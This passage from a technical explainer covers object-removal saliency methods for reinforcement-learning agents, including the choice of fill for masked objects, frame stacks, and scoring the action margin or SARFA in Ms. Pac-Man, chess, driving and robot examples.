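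Agents given a list of the objects' properties instead of pixels did even worse against the altered opponent, losing by the full 21 points. There is therefore a stronger case that objects are units that suit the reader than that they are units the network uses. An object's score on one screen does not show that the agent will treat the same kind of object the same way elsewhere.

### Changing an object instead of deleting it

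Deleting a ghost tests whether its presence matters, but not which of its properties matter. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, changed properties directly in a small strategy game that they built for a user study. At each decision the agent, a tank, has to attack one of four quadrants of the map. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damaging friends. The researchers made five kinds of change and recorded how much the network's predictions moved:

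- they removed an enemy tank;
- they turned a friend into an enemy, or the reverse;
- they made a large object small, or the reverse;
- they turned a city into a fort, or the reverse;
- they changed an object's hit points, the amount of damage it can take, by 30%.

Suppose a network predicts a return of 50 for attacking a large enemy fort, and 0 if the fort is deleted. The fort matters, but the reason could be its size, its strength or its side in the war. Now suppose the prediction is 45 if the fort is made small, 52 if it loses 30% of its hit points, and −40 if it is made friendly, so the prediction depends mostly on which side the fort is on.

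In Ms. Pac-Man, an analyst could redraw a dangerous ghost as an edible one. If the Q-value of moving towards it hardly changed, the network would not be distinguishing the two, a fault that deletion alone could easily miss. Deletion is still the better test of whether an object's presence matters, such as whether the agent would still go left without the cherry.

Changing an object's properties was easy in the strategy game because the network's input consisted of seven layers of 40 by 40 pixels, which recorded such things as hit points, cities and whether an object was a friend or an enemy. Anderson and colleagues turned a large fort into a small one by moving its pixels from one layer to another. On an ordinary game screen, someone has to draw the altered object convincingly. *HackAtari* (2024) instead overwrites the game's memory to change the colours or behaviour of objects, so that the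 game draws the new screen itself. The change has to be visible, because a network that has finished training will predict the same return as before if an experimenter turns a bonus into a penalty without changing the picture.

Testing properties also produces many more results to read. Anderson and colleagues trained a separate network for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts, and made five maps for each, or 30 maps for a single action. The effects are also hard to compare across properties, because switching sides is a much bigger change than losing 30% of one's hit points. The researchers scaled each map by the largest value found for that property and reward type over 16,855 games. A bright spot on the hit-point map therefore shows an effect that is large for a change in hit points but may still be smaller than a faint one on the friend-or-enemy map.

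## What should be painted where the object was?

An object score compares the network's prediction for a scene with its prediction for the same scene without one object. The first picture comes from the game, but the analyst has to make the second by painting over the object. The score is right only if the network responds to the painted picture as it would if the object had never been there.

Write ŝ for that ideal picture, the screen as the game would have drawn it without the object. The score then splits into two parts:

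w_o = [Q(s,a) − Q(ŝ,a)] + [Q(ŝ,a) − Q(s_o,a)]

The first bracket is the effect of the object, which the analyst wants to know. The second is the effect of the patch, that is, of every difference between the painted picture and the ideal one. Running the network on the masked observation gives only their sum.

Suppose the Q-value of going right is 8 with a ghost in view and would be 10 without it, so that the ghost's own effect is −2. Three fills of different quality might give these results:

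| Fill | Q-value after painting | Effect of the ghost | Effect of the patch | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Slightly wrong shade | 9.5 | −2 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Grey square | 5 | −2 | +5 | +3 |

With the grey square, the map would show the ghost as the agent's main reason for going right. A reader could not tell from the score alone that this is wrong.

### Painting over nothing

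One way to estimate the effect of the patch itself is to paint a patch of the same size, shape and fill over empty background. Suppose the grey square lowers the Q-value by 4, 4.5 and 5.5 on three empty stretches of corridor. The ghost's score of +3 is smaller than all three, so it is no evidence that the ghost supports the action. Subtracting the three control values from +3 gives −1, −1.5 and −2.5, which is close to the true −2. This assumes that a patch has the same effect wherever it lies, but a square beside Ms. Pac-Man may well matter more than one in a far corner. It is therefore better to place the control patches about as far from her as the ghost is, and to report the range of their effects.

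Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, removed pedestrians from real street images with an inpainting program, which fills a gap with plausible background, and measured how far the paths planned by six driving models moved. As a control, they also inpainted patches of empty road, which had 5–17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. Most of the measured change was therefore not due to the inpainting itself, although empty road is probably easier to fill convincingly than the kerbs and shopfronts behind many pedestrians.

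In the same experiment, Yang and colleagues darkened and tinted each image to resemble night, leaving the pedestrian in place. This change should not matter, but it moved the planned paths two to four times as far, on average, as removing the pedestrian did. The figures are not directly comparable, because re-lighting alters every pixel and a patch alters only a few. They do show that a model's sensitivity to appearance can easily hide a small effect of a real object.

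When the fill exactly matches a uniform background, the control cannot show whether something else lay underneath the object. Painting black on black changes nothing, so the control always gives zero, which confirms only that the colour is right.

### Flat colours

A small example shows how the common fills differ. Nine pixels in a row from a striped background have brightness 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, and an object of brightness 9 covers the middle three. A perfect fill would restore 4, 2, 4.

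| Fill | Middle three pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | a dark bar |
| Grey | 5, 5, 5 | a light bar |
| Blur, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours | 6.7, 9, 6.7 | the object, slightly softened |
| Copying inward from the edges | 2, 2, 2 | a gap in the stripes |
| Generated background | 4, 2, 4, if the generator continues the stripes | correct, or an invention |
| Redrawing by the game | 4, 2, 4 | correct |

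If the whole background were black, the black fill would also be correct, and the background-colour fill of Iyer and colleagues could match what the game would draw, pixel for pixel.

Filling in the background colour can go wrong even in simple games. If a ghost is passing over a pellet, painting out the ghost also deletes the pellet. Suppose the ghost alone has an effect of −2 and the pellet +0.5. If the two effects add up, the score will be −1.5, and the map will show all of it as the ghost's effect. A rectangular patch around a ghost can also cut a piece out of a nearby wall. Where the background has several colours, as at the edge of the river in Riverraid, no single colour is right for the whole patch.

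Black is the right fill for the agents that Blüml and colleagues trained on screens with everything but the objects blacked out. These agents have always seen black wherever there was no object, so blacking out one more object gives them a familiar kind of picture. But the resulting scores explain only these agents, not agents trained on the ordinary screen.

One option is to cover the object with a grey square, regardless of the background. Greydanus and colleagues object that the square adds its own colour and edges. In their example, a grey square increases an image classifier's confidence that the image shows an elephant. In a game, a grey block might resemble a wall or an enemy.

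Constant patches can cause errors even when they cover nothing important. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they covered irrelevant parts of the scan with black patches, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, the errors were consistently skewed towards "healthy", even when the patches avoided the central area where tumours were most likely.

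Researchers call this distortion *missingness bias*. An analyst who removed one of the irrelevant regions would wrongly conclude that it had been evidence for a tumour. Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is covered, so covering a pellet is probably less harmful than covering a quarter of the screen.

### Blur

Greydanus and colleagues wanted a change that took information away without adding any. Their method blurs a small area of the image around pixel (i, j):

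Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the original image, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask M controls how much of the blurred copy shows through. The Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, in which nearer pixels count for more. Its width, or standard deviation, is 3 pixels.

The mask is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the mask is scaled to 1 at its centre, the blurred copy makes up about 61% of the mixture 5 pixels away and 14% at 10 pixels. This gradual change avoids adding hard edges to the image. Greydanus and colleagues centre the mask on every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 positions on an 80 by 80 pixel image. They then enlarge the resulting grid of scores to the size of the screen.

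For the critic, which predicts the state value, the score at each position is

S = ½ (V − V′)²

where V is the prediction for the original images and V′ the prediction after the blur. For the actor, the score is half the sum of the squared changes in its outputs for the different actions, taken before the network converts them to probabilities.

Squaring the difference discards its sign. If blurring a ghost raises the state value by 2 and blurring a cherry lowers it by 2, both score 2, and the threat and the attraction look the same on the map. Squaring also exaggerates contrasts, since a change half as large gets only a quarter of the score. For the state value, an analyst can avoid both problems by using the plain difference V − V′.

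The blur removes less of a large object than of a small one. On a black background, a single bright pixel keeps only about 2% of its brightness at the centre of the blur, while a uniform square 12 pixels wide keeps about 91% at its centre. A low score for a large object may therefore just mean that the blur left most of the object visible.

In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) blurred objects in a robot's camera image to find out which ones affected its movements. Blurring the background had too little effect to be useful, so they added random noise there instead.

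Blur also changes what the score measures. Greydanus and colleagues describe it as adding uncertainty about location. In Pong, for example, it spreads out the ball's pixels, so the image no longer shows exactly where the ball is. The score then measures how much the network's output depends on information about the ball's exact position, whereas an object score is meant to compare a game with a ball to one without. For small objects on a plain background, the two scores may be similar, because the blur leaves almost nothing of the object.

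The technique is still in use. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same blur but measures the change in an inner layer of the network instead of in its output.

### Filling from the surroundings

Telea's inpainting method fills the gap with colours from around it. It starts at the boundary of the object and works inward, replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of the known pixels nearby. Known pixels count for more if they are close to the missing one, in line with the direction of filling, or on the contours of the boundary. The method then uses each filled pixel to help fill the next.

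Sundar describes this method in the part of the thesis on finding and masking objects. In the next part, which defines the object score, Sundar writes that the object is painted in the background colour. The two fills are the same on a uniform background, because any average of the surrounding pixels is the background colour. They differ where an object touches a wall or another object, and there a reader can't tell which fill produced the published maps.

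Filling from the surroundings assumes that the background next to the object continues behind it. This works for a smooth gradient, but averaging the surrounding pixels blurs fine texture and cannot restore a pellet that the object completely covered.

Inpainting also depends on a mask that covers the whole object. If the mask misses a thin edge of the ghost, the algorithm treats the leftover pixels as background and spreads the ghost's colour back into the gap. A slightly oversized mask avoids this. Yang and colleagues enlarged their masks by 9 pixels before using a learned inpainting program.

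### Generated backgrounds

Street scenes and kitchens have too much detail for averaging, so recent work on driving and robots fills the gap with new content from generative models trained on large numbers of images. Panda and colleagues chose this approach over flat colour, blur or pasting something on top. They wanted the masked pictures to stay close to the driving model's training images, so that any change in the plan would be caused by the missing object.

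A realistic patch can still be wrong. According to *CrimEdit* (2025), ordinary inpainting models often put random, unwanted objects in the gap, and a prompt such as "empty" or "background" tends not to prevent this. These models generate plausible content, and in a line of parked cars the most plausible content may be another car, in which case the score would measure the effect of replacing a car rather than removing it.

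Even when the gap is empty, several backgrounds may be equally plausible. It makes sense to generate m versions and average their predictions:

w_o = Q(s,a) − (1/m) · Σₖ Q(s_o,ₖ , a)

where s_o,ₖ is the k-th version. The same idea of averaging over realistic substitutes lies behind "on-manifold" Shapley values. A wide spread among the m predictions is a warning that the score depends on what the generator happened to paint.

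Objects in real scenes also leave traces outside their own outlines. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, point out that a car's shadow, its reflection or the red glare of its tail lights may still reveal it. They tested three removal programs and had five people rate the results from 1 to 5 for realism, completeness of removal, traces left behind and damage to the rest of the image. ObjectClear, which can edit beyond the mask to remove such traces, averaged 4.61, while the other two averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers then discarded any scene in which the object was still recognisable or the repair was obvious.

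These ratings show what people notice, but a network may respond to flaws that people overlook. Yang and colleagues used a separate object-detection network to check the removals. It detected the pedestrian in every original image and still detected one in 8.5% of the edited images. This check can catch failed removals, but the driving model may respond to traces that the detector misses.

Panda and colleagues found that removing objects with larger masks tended to move the plan further (a correlation of about 0.25), and they conclude that physically larger objects have more influence. But larger masks also leave the generator a larger area to fill in, which could produce the same pattern. Having the generator repaint patches of empty road of matching sizes would help separate the two explanations.

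Chance also contributes, because the model they studied samples its plans at random. When they ran it three times with different random seeds, only about 40% of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there. So some of the change an analyst attributes to an object would appear even if nobody edited the picture.

When a robot follows spoken or written instructions, removing an object can make its task meaningless. *IA-VLA* (2025) notes that inpainting "essentially pretends that objects do not exist", which could make an instruction impossible to interpret. If the instruction is to pick up the second cup from the left, deleting the first cup changes which cup it refers to. The robot's response then reflects both the missing cup and the changed task.

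### Deleting the object in the game

An experimenter who can edit the game's internal state doesn't need to paint anything. They can delete the object from that state and let the game draw the screen, including whatever was behind the object. Atrey and colleagues made their changes this way with ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games that allow such edits.

Such changes can last for a whole game. Blüml and colleagues tested agents in a version of Pong that hides the opponent's paddle, so they didn't need to paint a patch over it. The agents trained on masked screens still won by the full 21 points, while those given a list of object properties lost by about 21. This is strong evidence that the agents given the list depended on the paddle.

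Deleting an object from the game may produce a scene that the agent never met in training, such as a maze without Ms. Pac-Man, even though the game drew it correctly. Deletion can also trigger other events. If the experimenter deletes the last pellets in a maze, the game may start a new level. Most agents outside games have no simulator that can redraw their camera images without one object.

### Removing the object from the past

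Even a perfect fill doesn't remove an object's information if the network can get it elsewhere, for example from the older images in a frame stack. Suppose erasing a ghost from only the newest image raises the Q-value from 8 to 8.3, while erasing it from all four raises it to 10, giving object scores of −0.3 and −2. The first score measures only what the ghost's presence in the newest image adds to the older ones, but a reader could easily mistake it for the ghost's whole influence.

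The partly edited stack may also mean something in the game. In a game where objects never vanish, a ghost that is present in three images and absent from the fourth is an impossible sequence. But ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, so a ghost missing from one image is ordinary, and a well-trained network should treat it as still being there. The ghost's score would then be close to zero, and the map would wrongly suggest that the agent ignores ghosts.

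Erasing the object from every image in the stack avoids both problems and needs no extra forward passes, since the network receives the whole stack at once. If the background is generated, the filled-in patch should also be consistent from image to image, because flickering could look like movement.

Removing an object is harder when the agent is recurrent, because its memory may hold information from earlier images. Greydanus and colleagues studied recurrent agents but blurred only the newest image. As the ball approached in Pong, their map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, "not even the ball". They explain that the ball moves predictably, so the agent needs little information about it from each new image. If that is right, the agent may still rely on the ball's position in a way the map cannot show.

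To remove the ball from memory as well, an analyst would have to replay the game from the first image that showed the ball, erase it from every image, and feed the edited images through the network in order. The replay would have to use the agent's original actions so that everything else on the screen moved as before.

Greydanus and colleagues also tested the memory directly by shrinking its numbers by 1% and measuring how much the actor's output changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They acknowledge that the agent might be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The test also changes the whole memory at once, so it cannot show whether the memory contains the ball.

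Objects can leave traces in the scene. Ms. Pac-Man eats the dots along its path, so the corridors it has visited look different. Several partly trained agents in the same study seemed to use these corridors, rather than the character's image, to track its position. Painting out the character would leave this information about its position in place.

If a network has several inputs, the object has to be removed from each of them. If an agent also receives object channels and the analyst edits only the pixels, the network gets an empty corridor in one input and a ghost in the other. That combination never occurs in training if the detector works well. Iyer and colleagues use an object detector to produce the channels from the latest image, so running it again on the painted image would normally remove the ghost from its channel too.

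Removing the ghost from each input separately would also show how much the network relies on each one. Suppose the Q-value is 8 with everything in place, 8.2 with only the pixels erased, 9.5 with only the channel cleared, and 10 with both changes. The network would then be getting most of its information about the ghost from the channel. A map based on pixels alone would score the ghost at −0.2, when its full effect is −2.

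Cars have an equivalent problem when a pedestrian appears in more than one camera, or in the laser scanner (LiDAR) as well as the image. Yang and colleagues deleted the scanner's points inside the pedestrian's outline and used only scenes where no other camera showed the pedestrian. Manalu and colleagues followed each object through every frame and camera view. For one model, 157 objects required 1,332 masks, which people checked and corrected.

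Panda and colleagues avoided this work by giving the model a single still image and blanking all the other cameras. The object is then gone from every input, but with most of its cameras blank, the model may rank objects differently than it would in normal operation.

### Pictures that the game would never draw

Atrey and colleagues object more generally that painting bypasses the procedure the game uses to draw its screen. The result may be a picture that no state of the game could produce, and the Q-value then depends on how the network extrapolates from the pictures it was trained on.

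Atrey and colleagues divide changes to the input, which they call interventions, into three classes according to what else changes along with the pixels:

| Intervention | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | unchanged | unchanged | faint noise that alters the network's output |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | unchanged | mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
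| Fat-hand | changed | changed | moving the agent to a new position |

A fat-hand intervention is meant to test one thing but accidentally changes others too. Most saliency methods count as distortion in this scheme. Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that object-based methods might sometimes belong in the other two classes.

Object removal does not fit well in any row of the table. Painting out a ghost leaves the game's state alone, as a distortion does, but it changes whether a ghost is visible, which any viewer would consider meaningful. The analyst wants to change exactly one concept, but the patch may change others too, for example by deleting the pellet underneath.

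The argument about the drawing procedure also has a limit. A network receives only pixels, so if painting out a ghost gives exactly the picture that the game would have drawn without it, the Q-value will be the same. The argument's strength depends on how much the two pictures differ. For Atari games, an analyst can measure this by deleting the object from the game's state and comparing the picture the game then draws with the painted one. The argument is weak for a lone pellet on a plain background and much stronger for a grey square or a maze with no player.

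A common reply is that the response to a strange picture is still a fact about the network, which is true and can be useful. Hancock and colleagues worked with two robot policies that became less reliable when irrelevant objects lay on the counter. Their program blurred each irrelevant object in turn and inpainted only those whose blurring shifted the robot's planned movement by at least 2 millimetres.

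The clutter cut the success rate of a policy called Octo by 40%, and the selective method restored the rate to about its normal 67%. The blurred images were artificial, but the policy's responses to them identified objects that were causing real failures.

However, inpainting every irrelevant object did not restore Octo's performance. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training images had usually contained clutter, so a completely tidy counter was unfamiliar. The second policy, OpenVLA, improved by 20–25% with either method, so tidiness is not always a problem. But the Octo result suggests that a picture can look natural to a person and still be off-distribution for the network.

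The reply supports the modest conclusion that the network is sensitive to this part of the picture. A signed object score implies the stronger claim that the *ghost* lowers the predicted return by 2. In the opening example, the network's Q-value does drop to 5 when a grey square covers the ghost, but it is false that the ghost supports going right.

Some researchers instead retrain the network on masked pictures or alter its architecture so that it handles them better. This suits a developer who is building a new agent, but it does not help explain an existing one, because the retrained network may choose its actions for different reasons. *TAG* (2026) describes how to produce suitable training pictures for robots. The method erases the target object from a series of video frames, rebuilds the background, filters out poor results, and trains a policy on the rest.

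Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy that leaves the original classifier unchanged. They add a small correction to its raw outputs z,

R(z) = Wz + b

and choose the matrix W and vector b so that the corrected label for a masked input matches the original label for the unmasked one. On medical images, text and tables, this reduced missingness bias about as well as more expensive methods, and sometimes better.

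If the method were applied to Q-values, a correction that made predictions for masked observations match those for the originals could cancel the effects of real objects as well as those of the patches. Fitting the correction only to patches over empty background would avoid this, because the prediction there should be the same as for the unpainted picture.

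## Which change should be measured: the value of the action, or the choice between actions?

Even with a perfect fill, removing an object can lower the chosen action's Q-value for two reasons. The scene may have become worse, so that every action is worth less, or the chosen action may have become less valuable relative to the others. Only the second reason helps explain why the agent chose that action.

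### Two changes in one number

The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the state value:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Since Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a), the object score splits in the same way:

w_o = [V(s) − V(s_o)] + [A(s,a) − A(s_o,a)]

The first bracket measures how much the object improves the scene, and the second measures how much it helps the chosen action in particular. If the agent always takes the best action, V(s) is the highest Q-value. The chosen action's advantage is then zero before the object is removed, and it drops only if the removal makes another action better. The action margin, the chosen action's lead over the best alternative, is more informative because it also shows when that lead shrinks or grows while the chosen action remains the best.

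In the corridor example, the agent goes left because the Q-values are 10 for left and 8 for right, a margin of 2. Removing each object has these effects:

| Object removed | Object score | Part due to V | Part due to advantage | New margin | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | +3 | +3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pellet | +2.5 | +2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Ghost | −0.5 | −2 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |

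The cherry has the largest object score but does not affect the choice, because it is equally easy to reach either way. The ghost affects the choice most, but it has the smallest score and is the faintest object on the map because two effects almost cancel. Removing it makes the scene worth 2 more but puts left 1.5 behind right.

Measuring the margin needs no extra forward passes. Unlike the object score, the margin also stays the same when a badly chosen fill lowers all the Q-values by the same amount.

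Some networks compute the state value and the advantages separately. Wang, Schaul and colleagues built one in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). It has a stream of layers for each and combines their outputs into Q-values. They drew gradient maps of both streams for the driving game Enduro. The value stream responded to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score display. The advantage stream responded little when the road was clear but strongly when a car was immediately ahead.

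The margin between the best and second-best actions can be tiny compared with their values. In Seaquest, Wang, Schaul and colleagues found an average margin of about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. If objects were scored by the change in value, one that raised every Q-value by 1% would score about 0.15, nearly four times the margin, without affecting the choice.

### How SARFA scores the choice

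In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) criticised the object score of Iyer and colleagues for mixing these effects. Their alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), uses two criteria. Under *specificity*, an object should score highly only if removing it lowers the chosen action's value more than the values of the other actions. Under *relevance*, an object should score low if removing it mainly changes how the other actions compare with one another.

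The calculation has five steps:

1. Convert the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function: P(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b), where b runs over all the actions.
2. Measure how much the chosen action's share falls when the object is removed: Δp = P(s,a) − P(s_o,a).
3. Leave out the chosen action and apply the softmax to the rest, before and after the removal. Call these shares R(s,b) and R(s_o,b). Their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D = Σ_b R(s_o,b) · ln[R(s_o,b)/R(s,b)], is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ.
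4. Turn the divergence into a similarity between 0 and 1: K = 1/(1 + D).
5. Take the harmonic mean: S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. For example, the harmonic mean of Δp = 0.6 and K = 0.1 is 0.17, while their ordinary average is 0.35. An object therefore needs both a large Δp and a large K to score highly.

In the corridor, the results are:

| Object removed | Share of "left" | Δp | K | SARFA score |
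|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | | | |
| Cherry | 0.88 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pellet | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ghost | 0.18 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.82 |

The margin gives the same ranking. K is always 1 here because right is the only other action, so its share of the remainder cannot change.

Now add a passage leading up, with a Q-value of 8:

| Object removed | Q, left | Q, right | Q, up | Δp | K | SARFA score |
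|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 8 | | | |
| Cherry | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pellet | 7.5 | 8 | 8 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Ghost | 10.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Removing the ghost makes moving right much better than moving up, so their shares of the remainder go from 50% each to 97% and 3%. K drops to 0.64, and the ghost now ranks below the pellet, even though removing the ghost still causes the largest fall in the margin.

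### The white queen and the pawn on c6

Puri and colleagues illustrate the two demands with a position in which the chess program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6. The move traps Black's rook and queen, and it works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop.

The white queen on d1 plays no part in this tactic. Removing it makes all of White's moves worse by roughly the same amount, so the object score is large but Δp is small. SARFA therefore gives the queen a low score. It gives the knight a high score because removing the knight lowers the value of the bishop move in particular.

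A black pawn on c6 shows why the method includes relevance. Removing the pawn makes another move, bishop to b4, more attractive but leaves the value of the chosen move, bishop to b6, unchanged, so the object score for bishop to b6 is zero. The share of bishop to b6 still falls, because the shares must add up to 1, so Δp alone would give the pawn some importance. The similarity K reduces that importance.

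Puri and colleagues also tested SARFA on 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move. Three strong players, rated above 2200, marked the pieces that mattered for that move, and a piece counted as marked if at least two of them chose it. SARFA reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen marked piece scored higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one about 92% of the time. This was better than the methods of Iyer and colleagues and Greydanus and colleagues. The harmonic mean of Δp and K also did better than either alone, and better than their average, geometric mean or minimum.

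The AUC remained 0.92 when the researchers first removed a random piece that the experts had not marked, so the scores do not depend heavily on such pieces. Chess also avoids the problem of choosing what to put in place of a removed object, because an empty square is an ordinary part of the game.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) object in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that the experts marked what matters for the *correct* move, which may not be what influenced the program's choice. Puzzles also unusually favour a method that scores the choice, because one move is far better than the rest, while many ordinary positions have several moves of nearly equal value. Puri and colleagues also tested whether the maps helped players solve puzzles, which is a separate question from whether the maps match the experts' markings.

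### Where the formula runs into trouble

The softmax depends on the scale of the Q-values, although the agent's choices do not. If every reward in the corridor were multiplied by 10, the Q-values would grow tenfold and the agent would still go left, but the SARFA scores of the pellet and ghost would both round to 1.00. Dividing the original rewards by 10 would give scores of 0.12 and 0.16. Similarly, in chess, the softmax gives a move rated one pawn better than another odds of about 2.7 to 1 if the program counts in pawns, but overwhelming odds if it counts in hundredths of a pawn. Since DQN agents differ in how they clip or scale rewards, SARFA scores from two agents are not directly comparable.

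An analyst could divide the Q-values by a typical margin before applying the softmax, but would then have to decide which margin is typical. Changing the units of the Q-values also changes how far the margin falls when an object is removed, but it multiplies every object's fall by the same factor, so the ranking and relative sizes of the falls stay the same.

SARFA is designed to score objects that support the chosen action, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an object opposes the action, removing it makes the action more attractive, so Δp is negative and the harmonic mean is no longer meaningful. With Δp = −0.5, the formula gives −2 if K = 1 but +4 if K = 0.4. An analyst has to set such scores to zero or handle them separately. The fall in margin is still meaningful when it is negative. If removing a second ghost on the left raised the margin from 2 to 4, the fall would be −2, showing that the agent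 went left in spite of that ghost.

Removing a chess piece can make some moves illegal and others newly possible. In SARFA, Puri and colleagues compare only moves that are legal both before and after the removal, and they never remove a king. If the analyst removes the bishop that moves to b6, the chosen move no longer exists and SARFA cannot score it. If removing a pawn opens a file for a winning rook move, SARFA leaves that move out of the comparison, so the map does not show the pawn's role in blocking it. This problem does not arise in Ms. Pac-Man, because the network outputs a Q-value for every direction, even one blocked by a wall.

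The choice of formula also makes results hard to compare across publications. In their appendix, Huber and colleagues define K as the KL divergence D itself instead of 1/(1 + D). With that definition, the pellet in the three-way example would score 0 because removing it leaves the comparison between right and up unchanged, even though SARFA is supposed to give a higher score in that case. The error may be only in the write-up.

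### Relevance to which question?

The ghost scores lower in the three-way example because the scoring is designed to mark down objects that change how the alternatives compare. But a ghost that makes going right dangerous is a good reason to go left *rather than right*. Similarly, the pawn on c6 helps explain why Stockfish preferred b6 to b4.

*BXRL* (2026) draws on research in philosophy and psychology showing that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the alternative unstated. A good answer cites a cause in the history of what happened that is absent from the history of the alternative. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) aims to answer this kind of question for chess programs, using ideas such as passed pawns and restricted pieces to explain why a program prefers one move to another.

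In the three-way example, the most important object depends on the question:

| Question | Measure | Highest-ranked object |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the predicted return for left so high? | fall in Q(s, left) | cherry (3) |
| Why left rather than right? | fall in Q(s, left) − Q(s, right) | ghost (3.5) |
| Why left rather than up? | fall in Q(s, left) − Q(s, up) | pellet (2.5) |
| What supports left without changing how right and up compare? | SARFA | pellet (0.71) |

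The ghost scores zero for "rather than up" because removing it raises the values of left and up equally. Showing this requires a separate map for each alternative action, so an agent with 18 actions would need 17 maps. In practice, an analyst might show only the comparison with the best alternative.

Explaining the predicted return is also a reasonable aim. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, divides a program's evaluation of a position among the pieces and contrasts this with SARFA, which explains the chosen move. In one position, a white pawn on f4 helps Black because it gets in the way of a checkmate by White. A player would want to know this regardless of which move the program recommends.

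Huber and colleagues tested the distinction on 1,000 observations from each of four Atari games. They started with a blacked-out screen and uncovered pixels in the order given by each method's map. If the map is right, the network's output should recover quickly. They used the Q-value to indicate the state value and the advantage to indicate the choice.

In Ms. Pac-Man, a map made by blacking out square patches scored 3.08 for the Q-value, against 0.83 for SARFA. For the advantage, SARFA scored higher, with 1.70 against 1.23. The order also reversed in Frostbite, but in Breakout another method was best on both measures. In the maps the researchers inspected, SARFA never highlighted the score display, while all the other methods regularly did. The display is useful for judging how well the game is going but not much use for choosing which way to move.

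### Agents without Q-values

The actor in an actor-critic agent outputs *logits*, raw numbers that a softmax turns into the policy's probabilities. An analyst can therefore compare at least three quantities, which explain different things.

Greydanus and colleagues use half the sum of the squared changes in the logits as their score. But adding the same number to every logit changes this score without changing the probabilities. If the logits for left and right are 2 and 0, the agent goes left with probability 0.88. Removing one object might change them to 5 and 3, which gives a score of ½(3² + 3²) = 9 but leaves the policy unchanged. Removing another might change them to 2 and 1, which scores only 0.5 but lowers the probability to 0.73. The difference between the two logits avoids this problem because it equals the logarithm of the odds between the two actions. It is the actor's counterpart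 to the action margin.

The change in the *probability* of the chosen action is easier to understand. It is also better grounded than SARFA's shares, because the agent draws its actions from these probabilities. However, it can hide large effects when the probability is close to 1. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.99 looks negligible, but the odds drop about a hundredfold.

The change in the *critic's value* shows how the object affects the return the network predicts. After training, the critic plays no part in choosing actions. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) therefore makes separate gradient maps for the policy and the value. As image resolution rose, the areas the policy relied on became smaller and more focused in one of the two network designs the paper examines, but stayed diffuse in the other.

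A feature can change an agent's behaviour without changing its return. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a car that follows road signs. At the first junction an arrow points right, but both roads are equally long. If the car could not see the arrow, it would turn at random, so the probability of turning right would fall from 1 to 0.5 while the expected return stayed at 8. At the next junction a wrong turn leads off the map. Hiding the arrow there has the same effect on the probability, but the expected return falls from 9 to 4. Measuring the probability shows that the arrow guides both turns, but we need to measure the return to see that only the second matters for reaching the destination.

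A measure of choice should also be close to zero when an agent always makes the same choice. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) found this in *ReShap* for a Ms. Pac-Man agent that took the same action whatever was on the screen. A critic's predictions could still have varied from scene to scene.

The formula for agents that output a single action averages the actions as numbers. This works for two actions coded as −1 and +1. But if up, right, left and down are numbered 1 to 4, the average of right and down is left. Averaging the probability of each action avoids this problem.

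Robots often output a continuous movement instead of choosing from a list of actions. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blur random parts of a robot's camera image and measure the squared change in its predicted movement. If the policy is a normal distribution with mean movement μ and fixed standard deviation σ, this squared change is proportional to the KL divergence between the policies for the original and blurred images, |μ − μ_o|²/(2σ²), where μ_o is the mean movement for the blurred image.

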